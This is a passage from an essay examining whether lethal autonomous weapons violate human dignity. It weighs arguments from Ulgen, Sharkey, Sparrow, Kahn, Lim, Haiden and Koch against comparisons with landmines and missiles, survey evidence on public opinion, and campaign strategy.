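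One answer to the point about viruses is that nobody appoints a virus to decide who should die. English lords once had the privilege of trial by other lords. A defender of the Waldron version could say that everyone now has a similar claim to have a fellow human decide whether to kill them, and that whoever sends the machine denies them this.

Pop's question about rank is harder to answer. If people rank higher than machines because they can reason, the claim weakens as machines reason better. It would be safer to base the ranking on responsibility, since only a person can answer for a killing. That would bring the argument back to Asaro's point about who can hold the authority to kill.

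### A stricter Kantian argument

Pop is aware that her first account is a loose version of Kant's. For Kant, autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself by universal moral principles, which is more than freedom to choose. The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen (2017) uses this stricter idea. In *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, she distinguishes between relative and objective ends. A relative end is something people happen to want, and something equivalent can replace it, whereas a person is an objective end and irreplaceable. On her view, someone who uses an autonomous weapon to kill an enemy in the hope of preventing harm to others puts a relative end above an objective one. Counting the lives saved does not justify the killing, because the calculation already treats those who die as objects.

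Ulgen also objects to what she calls a hierarchy of human dignity. An army that replaces its soldiers with machines protects its own people at all costs and so places their dignity above that of the people it targets. Commanders, programmers and remote pilots are also spared the decision to kill another human being and do not see the consequences.

Neither point distinguishes autonomous weapons from other weapons. An infantryman who shoots an enemy to protect his comrades also takes a life in the hope of preventing harm, so the argument about ends seems to rule out most killing in war. The argument about hierarchy applies to any weapon that soldiers can use from a safe distance, and Ulgen herself applies it to remote pilots. Her later article *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2020) also covers semi-autonomous weapons such as drones. Her position is consistent, but it confirms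 Pop's suspicion more than it answers it.

A Kantian might say instead that a soldier can at least recognise the enemy as a person before firing. Zając doubts that this recognition is common or that anyone has a right to it. He argues that soldiers in combat treat their enemies as threats, and that a robot with no need to protect itself could take more risks to capture them alive. In his view, people have a right to be treated in certain ways, but not to have whoever kills them think of them in a certain way. If he is right, a machine that gives enemy soldiers everything they are owed under the laws of war respects their dignity.

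The claim that a killer's state of mind doesn't matter is plausible for a frightened soldier in a trench, whose feelings make little difference to the person he shoots. It is less plausible when nobody pays any attention to the person being killed. If a hospital let software switch off a patient's life support, the family could reasonably complain that no one had looked at the case, even if every doctor would have made the same decision. But an army owes its enemies much less than a hospital owes its patients, and the Kantian still has to show that it owes them this kind of attention.

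### Whether autonomous weapons are special

Sharkey tries a broader account of dignity, from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Nussbaum holds that a life worthy of human dignity requires a threshold level of ten capabilities (things a person is able to do or be). Sharkey argues that autonomous weapons would damage at least four: living a life of normal length, moving freely, developing emotionally without overwhelming fear, and having control over one's environment. Like Birnbacher's list, this argument applies best to people who have to live near the weapons. It also fails to distinguish autonomous weapons from others, since artillery shortens lives and spreads fear too.

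She then gives three possible answers to whether autonomous weapons offend dignity in a way that other weapons do not. One is that all war offends dignity, whatever the weapon. Another is that any weapon offends dignity if it causes extreme suffering or humiliation, which would put autonomous weapons alongside chemical and nuclear ones. The third is that autonomous weapons are different, because a machine that decides to kill cannot understand or value the life it takes.

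If weapons are judged by the suffering they cause, autonomous weapons might sometimes be better than others. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* raises the possibility that precise weapons that kill at once would spare people a long and degrading death. But a remotely piloted drone could carry the same precise missile, so this argument supports precision more than autonomy.

Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons compromise dignity, but that other weapons do too, as do some civilian uses of robots, such as leaving old people entirely in their care. She also concludes that dignity is not the most compelling reason for a ban. She does not refute the view that a machine's decision to kill is a special wrong. She avoids relying on it mainly because people disagree about what dignity means. That disagreement is a good reason for campaigners to be careful, but it does not show that the view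 is false.

Sharkey illustrates the problem with KAIST, a South Korean university that faced calls for a boycott from scientists abroad. Its president promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Sharkey grants that such language is useful in campaigns, but she cannot tell what else the promise rules out. It might cover all military research, or only weapons that break the laws of war.

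### The limits of machines

Amanda Sharkey is most convinced by the objection that machines cannot do what the laws of war require. She thinks no set of rules will always separate civilians from combatants, and that machines lack the understanding to manage without one. A person might realise that insurgents are burying their dead, or that someone has forced children to carry rifles. Proportionality is another problem. According to the roboticist Noel Sharkey, it is easy to choose the munition that would kill the fewest children near a school, but hard to decide whether the military advantage justifies any attack there. Amanda Sharkey sees no good reason to expect that engineers could program or train a machine to understand what is morally acceptable.

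This position was stronger in 2018 than it is in late 2026. Modern AI systems learn from examples, so engineers do not have to write complete rules for recognising a civilian. General-purpose models can describe what people in a photograph seem to be doing and discuss whether an attack would be proportionate. Perišić wrote in 2025 that most research found autonomous weapons unable to comply with the laws of war, although experts expected this to change soon. She supports this with studies from 2022, before much of the recent progress.

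A model that can discuss a photograph may still fail in combat, where the camera is damaged and the enemy is trying to fool it. The setting also matters a great deal. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) contrasts attacks on individual fighters in a crowded city with the defence of a ship against incoming aircraft, where it is much easier to imagine a machine staying within the law. Sharkey's objection will therefore probably stop applying to weapons used at sea long before it stops applying to those used in a city.

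Sharkey could reply that accuracy is not enough. She writes that a machine could conform to the laws of war only if it became a moral agent, capable of empathic concern for people. No targeting test could show that a machine was one. But this turns her objection into one of principle, and she would have to explain why a killing that follows every rule is wrong if the killer feels no empathy. If lawful conduct is enough instead, her objection weakens as the machines improve, which is why *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* prefers an argument less open to "technological fixes".

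## Disputed points: other weapons, lives saved and public opinion

### One target, four weapons

The laws of war allow an attack on an armed enemy sergeant who is walking along a track with no civilians nearby. He could die from a rifle shot, a missile fired from hundreds of kilometres away, a landmine or an autonomous weapon. If the dignity argument is about machine decisions, its objection to the autonomous weapon should not apply to the other three. Defenders of the argument usually say that nobody considered the victim, that nobody could have shown him mercy, or that the weapon could not grasp the value of a life.

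| Weapon | Did a human consider this person? | Could anyone have spared him? | Could the killer grasp the value of a life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Yes, if only for a second | Yes, until the shot | Yes |
| Long-range missile | As someone at a location, perhaps not as an individual | Yes, until launch | The officer who launched it could |
| Landmine | No | Not after soldiers have laid it | The soldier who laid it could, the mine could not |
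| Autonomous weapon | No, only a description that he fits | Only if someone can recall it or its software tells it to hold fire | The commander who launched it could, the machine could not |

The landmine hardly differs from the autonomous weapon on these questions, though the rifle differs on all of them. A mine may even be worse, since engineers could program an autonomous weapon to recognise surrender. A defender of the dignity argument can accept this and condemn mines too. Most states have joined a 1997 treaty against antipersonnel mines, but campaigners won it by arguing that mines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The treaty is therefore poor evidence that a mine wrongs the soldier who steps on it.

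The missile is a harder case, because few people think that every missile strike on soldiers is wrong. A defender could say that the officer chose the people on this track, while the commander of the autonomous weapon supplied only a description. But the officer may know only that enemy troops often use the track. The test seems to allow attacks on particular people but not on whoever turns up, so some missile strikes fail it too.

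### Respect between persons

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow looks for the difference between autonomous weapons and other weapons in the relation between killer and killed. He starts from Thomas Nagel's view that people must treat each other as persons even in war. A soldier who checks whether someone is a civilian grants that this person might have a right not to be attacked, and so acknowledges the person's humanity. When a machine selects the target, nobody seems to have that relation with the person targeted.

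Sparrow acknowledges the objection that the machine may be only a tool, in which case the relation holds between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates rarely knows who is there, and soldiers who lay a mine cannot know who will step on it. If they can still respect their victims, so can a commander who launches an autonomous weapon. But Sparrow replies that the more supporters praise the machine's ability to make complex decisions alone, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out the commander's intention.

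Much of the dispute depends on whether the machine is a tool or decides for itself whom to kill. If it is a tool, the sergeant's killer is a commander who has a conscience and can answer for the death, but if the machine decides, nobody with a conscience chose him as a target.

Sparrow's final argument is meant to hold even if the machine is a tool. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on convention. Sparrow thinks most people already see sending a robot to kill someone as contemptuous, and that this shared understanding helps make it contemptuous. The same missile might kill the sergeant whether it came from a helicopter or an autonomous weapon. But a commander who launches the autonomous weapon has not fired the missile herself, so she has used a different method of killing, which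 can itself be disrespectful.

Sparrow's argument distinguishes autonomous weapons from cruise missiles without claiming that the victim would notice the difference, but it depends on public attitudes. He accepts in a note that people may get used to the weapons, as they did to artillery and submarines, and that his argument would then no longer hold. His best defence is that a convention binds people while it lasts, so a gesture that insults mourners today is an insult even if nobody will mind it in fifty years.

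Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, objects that opponents have not agreed on a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that is always inconsistent with dignity. Poor targeting does not qualify because future autonomous weapons may not have this flaw, and the lack of a human who considers the victim does not qualify because mines lack one too.

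The best reply is that a ban can be justified even if autonomous weapons are not the only weapons that violate dignity. Poison gas would not become acceptable if some other weapon burned the lungs in the same way. An opponent of autonomous weapons could object that no human decided that this person should die, and accept that the same objection condemns mines. The opponent would then have to give up the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely wrong, a claim Amanda Sharkey already doubted. The opponent would also still have to show that killing without such a decision is always inconsistent with dignity, even when the machine protects civilians.

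### Emotion and consciousness

Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, reduces the argument to the premises that autonomous weapons always kill disrespectfully and that it is wrong to kill anyone disrespectfully. The first premise assumes what opponents of the weapons have to prove, unless they can name a relevant capacity that humans have and machines lack. Lim looks most closely at emotion, which is a candidate because a soldier can feel what it means to take a life.

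Lim replies that soldiers in battle have little time for such feelings, and that emotion can make them kill the wrong people. He quotes the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett on an American helicopter gunner in Iraq in 2007 who mistook a journalist's camera for a gun. By her account, eleven unarmed people died. Lim also sees no good reason to think that only brains like ours could produce emotions, since animals with very different nervous systems feel pain. He thinks similar replies work against Sparrow's appeal to human intention.

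Lim helps the defenders on one point. Birnbacher holds that it makes no difference to victims who or what kills them. Lim counters with *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who does not know that his whole life is a television programme. The man feels no humiliation, but the producers still seem to violate his dignity.

Defenders can also distinguish having a capacity from using it. A judge who daydreams through a trial fails the defendant, and others can blame or replace her. But her failure does not make it acceptable to hold trials without a judge. Likewise, a soldier who kills thoughtlessly neglects a duty that a machine cannot have. This answers Lim's point about battle better than his point about machines with emotions. If engineers built a weapon that felt the weight of killing, defenders would have to let it decide or explain why emotion was not enough.

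Haiden (2025) argues in *Non-conscious on conscious violence* that the missing capacity is consciousness, meaning subjective experience. A future weapon might weigh human life more carefully than a tired soldier does, but Heyns would presumably still object. Haiden thinks the most promising explanation is that the machine experiences nothing when it kills.

Haiden nevertheless doubts that killing by a non-conscious machine always violates dignity. An army could count every death and make those who launched the weapons justify each one, so its leaders need not come to regard enemies as vermin. A machine that reliably stops when people drop their weapons may be safer to surrender to than a vengeful soldier. The people who launch the machines can remain moral agents, just as generals far from the front do.

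The remaining argument is that the act expresses disrespect. Haiden imagines a newspaper that sends a critic with no appreciation of music to review a pianist. Even if the critic works conscientiously, the newspaper seems to have slighted the pianist. But the pianist might be glad of a review by someone widely read. Haiden concludes that people can interpret such signals in different ways and need to settle which acts really express respect.

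Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, whom Haiden quotes, offer the defenders a better reply. They argue that the wrong lies in the targeting process, which turns a person into a statistical pattern, whatever message anyone takes from it. They also say that the machines cannot assess everything that makes a person liable to attack, but engineers may be able to overcome this limit. Lack of consciousness does not distinguish autonomous weapons from mines either, and it matters only if the machine, rather than the commander, decides.

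### Ten deaths or six

Suppose an army plans a hundred attacks on fighters in and around villages. Ten civilians will die if soldiers choose the targets, and six will die if autonomous weapons choose them. The attacks are otherwise the same.

Asaro's proposal to use the machine as an adviser can often remove the conflict, if operators heed its warnings. If they ignore half of the warnings that would have saved the four additional lives, eight civilians die. The army could instead let the software block a shot but never start one. At most six civilians would then die, and perhaps fewer, because people will catch some of the machine's mistakes. The army may miss some lawful targets when the software wrongly blocks a shot.

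A machine cannot refer hard cases to a human if jamming has cut the link to its operator, or if it must fire within a second. Sparrow points out that militaries want autonomy partly for such conditions. Submarines have to avoid communicating, and satellites would be among the first targets in a war between major powers. He also argues that a machine could not pick out the hard cases, because recognising one takes the same judgement as resolving it. That seems too strong, since a doctor can often tell that a case is beyond her.

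Suppose the army cannot consult an operator, and its only alternative is to send infantry who will kill the ten. Calling off the attacks would leave the enemy free to massacre people elsewhere. Someone who thinks dignity forbids using the autonomous weapon even to save four lives may cite the German ruling on hijacked airliners, but that case differs because the state could refrain from killing the passengers, while the army will kill civilians whichever option it chooses. The four who would die only if humans chose the targets also have dignity. The defender therefore has to claim that killing by machine is so wrong that the army should kill four more people to avoid it.

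Sparrow rejects the argument that autonomous weapons are justified if they kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. He argues that nobody can excuse negligently killing two civilians by pointing out that other armies would have killed three, and he thinks we can reasonably expect soldiers to obey the law perfectly even though they seldom do. But a commander who sends infantry knowing they will kill ten civilians does not look less negligent than one who sends the machines. The villagers might well prefer the machines. Sparrow calls such consent coerced, because they would rather face neither. He is right that their consent cannot justify the attack, but if it is going ahead regardless, they have a strong claim to the less deadly method.

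Kahn makes a similar case with an officer who must capture a position in a just war. The only soldiers available would attack civilians, while advanced autonomous weapons very rarely would. Kahn thinks dignity permits the officer to use the weapons, and requires the officer to use them if taking the position would also prevent atrocities. In another version, a disciplined company is available, but the weapons are still more accurate. Kahn thinks the officer must still use the weapons, unless something else counts against it.

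Kahn is willing to grant that the machines express contempt for enemy soldiers. He ranks this below "basic" violations, which damage people's ability to direct their own lives. These include torture, enslavement and failing to protect civilians when one could. He holds that preventing basic violations comes first, though he admits that he states this rather dogmatically. A defender can reply that in the original case the machines are only a lesser evil than war criminals, but this reply fails in the case of the disciplined company. There, the defender would have to count being killed without a human decision as a basic violation too, which is difficult because the enemy soldier loses his life and his future either way.

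In *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics*, Bernhard Koch of the Institute for Theology and Peace in Hamburg raises the possibility that dignity might also favour machines if they gave people a quicker death. But he notes that this standard would require a threshold, for example that dying for ten minutes does not violate dignity but dying for an hour does. He thinks such thresholds are of little use in politics.

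Koch puts more weight on recognition. Most people would let a robot remove their appendix if it was safer than a surgeon, because the operation is for their benefit. Killing does not benefit the person killed, and Koch thinks the killer must at least be aware of killing a human being. An army that sends a machine without consciousness evades this requirement. Koch concedes that the argument rests on intuition and may be shaky. It also fits the sergeant better than the villagers. They are more like the patient, because a more accurate machine benefits them, and a patient would be persuaded by a figure like six deaths instead of ten.

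### What people object to

Campaigners often cite public opposition to autonomous weapons, and the Martens clause, which refers to the "dictates of public conscience", gives them a legal reason to do so. Sparrow's argument also depends on public opinion, since he thinks shared attitudes help determine what is disrespectful. Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in December 2020. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021), 62% opposed the use of such weapons and 21% supported it.

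These figures do not show why people object. The political scientist Michael Horowitz pointed out in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that someone who opposes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones. Among the opponents in the Ipsos poll, about 66% thought the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% thought they would be unaccountable and 42% worried about malfunctions. Many evidently had both moral and practical objections.

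Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, measured moral objection separately. In January 2026 they surveyed 9,000 people on six military uses of AI, with 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. The least popular use in every country was a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but average support for it fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89.

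Respondents also rated three statements of principle, such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Those who agreed more strongly were less supportive of the autonomous system, with a standardized coefficient of −0.17. Believing that AI benefits society was much more strongly linked to support, with a coefficient of 0.74. So people can object on moral grounds without mentioning error, but this objection explains only part of their attitudes. The survey did not vary the machine's performance, so it could not show whether people would still object if the machine made fewer mistakes.

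In an experiment reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) asked 999 Americans in June 2022 to imagine a UN-backed strike on a suspected Boko Haram camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could use a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous one. The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the story, with different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents and about officers' accountability.

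When people had no information about risk, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. When they were told that both drones carried the same risk, the odds of preferring it doubled, to a share of roughly 13%. When the piloted drone was slightly more likely to hit civilians, the odds rose another tenfold, to a share of about 60%. A larger gap in risk made no significant further difference, and neither did telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths.

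Fear of error therefore explains much, but not all, of the opposition. Most people still wanted a human pilot when the risks were equal, and some wanted one even when the pilot was much more likely to hit civilians. They may have objected on moral grounds or disbelieved the figures. In a separate survey, 300 Americans who received no figures put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

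Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka also asked about dignity. In a follow-up with 836 of the original participants, those more concerned about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many chose it anyway when the piloted drone was riskier. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 41% said that being killed by a computer program was less ethical than being killed by a human pilot, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. People can evidently share campaigners' moral objection without putting it in terms of dignity.

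Risk also affects public opinion outside the United States. In *Mind over Metal* (2026), Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues published an experiment conducted in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting risk had a similar effect in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

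This evidence matters to lawyers who treat the Martens clause as an independent test, because an opinion that changes with a small difference in accuracy looks more like a judgement about safety than a dictate of conscience. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that how stable people's attitudes are depends on their moral conviction and on whether they care about a weapon's inherent character or its results. The respondents who rejected the autonomous drone at any level of risk are the best evidence of conscience, but they are a minority. The people in these studies also mostly judged how armies should kill other people. Ukrainians, for example, were not among the nine publics that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed.

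Public opinion does not settle the philosophical question. Majorities have approved of slavery and public executions, and killing by a machine could wrong the victim even if nobody objected. Sparrow's argument depends more on public opinion, because it would no longer hold if people stopped seeing such killings as disrespectful. But preferring the more accurate drone does not show that they have stopped, since someone may find killing by a machine disrespectful and still choose it to spare the villagers.

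### Whether campaigners should lead with dignity

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that opponents of these weapons should put human dignity first. They explain that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions succeeded by stressing the danger to civilians, and that opponents of autonomous weapons took over that message. Rosert and Sauer share the concern but expect better technology to weaken the argument. They add that focusing on civilians makes it easier for governments to settle for restrictions that still allow the weapons where there are few civilians, such as at sea, and implies that machines may kill soldiers. They answer the complaint that dignity is vague by pointing out that "civilian" and "proportionality" are vague too, and the laws of war depend on both. They would avoid relying on the Martens clause because its disputed meaning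 would draw campaigners back into legal argument.

The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker, writing for The Strategy Bridge, finds dignity an awkward basis for a ban. He expects armies to prefer weapons that can switch between remote control and autonomy, so outsiders often won't be able to tell whether a particular death violated anyone's dignity. Baker accepts that a wrong can be real even if no one witnesses it. But the rules of war mostly aim to reduce physical suffering, and he thinks states are more likely to obey rules that reflect how they actually fight. He adds that some may reject dignity as a Western idea, and notes that by 2018 China's written submissions to the UN talks had raised nearly all the usual objections except the one based on dignity.

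Koch is more sympathetic to the dignity argument but doubts that enough people will find it plausible. He advises campaigners to stress the risks to international security. This is good advice because the security argument, like the dignity argument, would still hold if targeting improved. Two accurate machines can still escalate a crisis faster than anyone can stop them. But the security argument applies less to the sergeant on the track if his side has no such weapons and there is no crisis to escalate.

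Few respondents in the American surveys connected dignity with the objection that a machine must not decide who dies, which suggests that campaigners who object on principle should state that objection plainly. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka recommend combining the moral argument with warnings about mistakes. That would probably win more support now, but people persuaded by the warnings may change sides once the machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers do.
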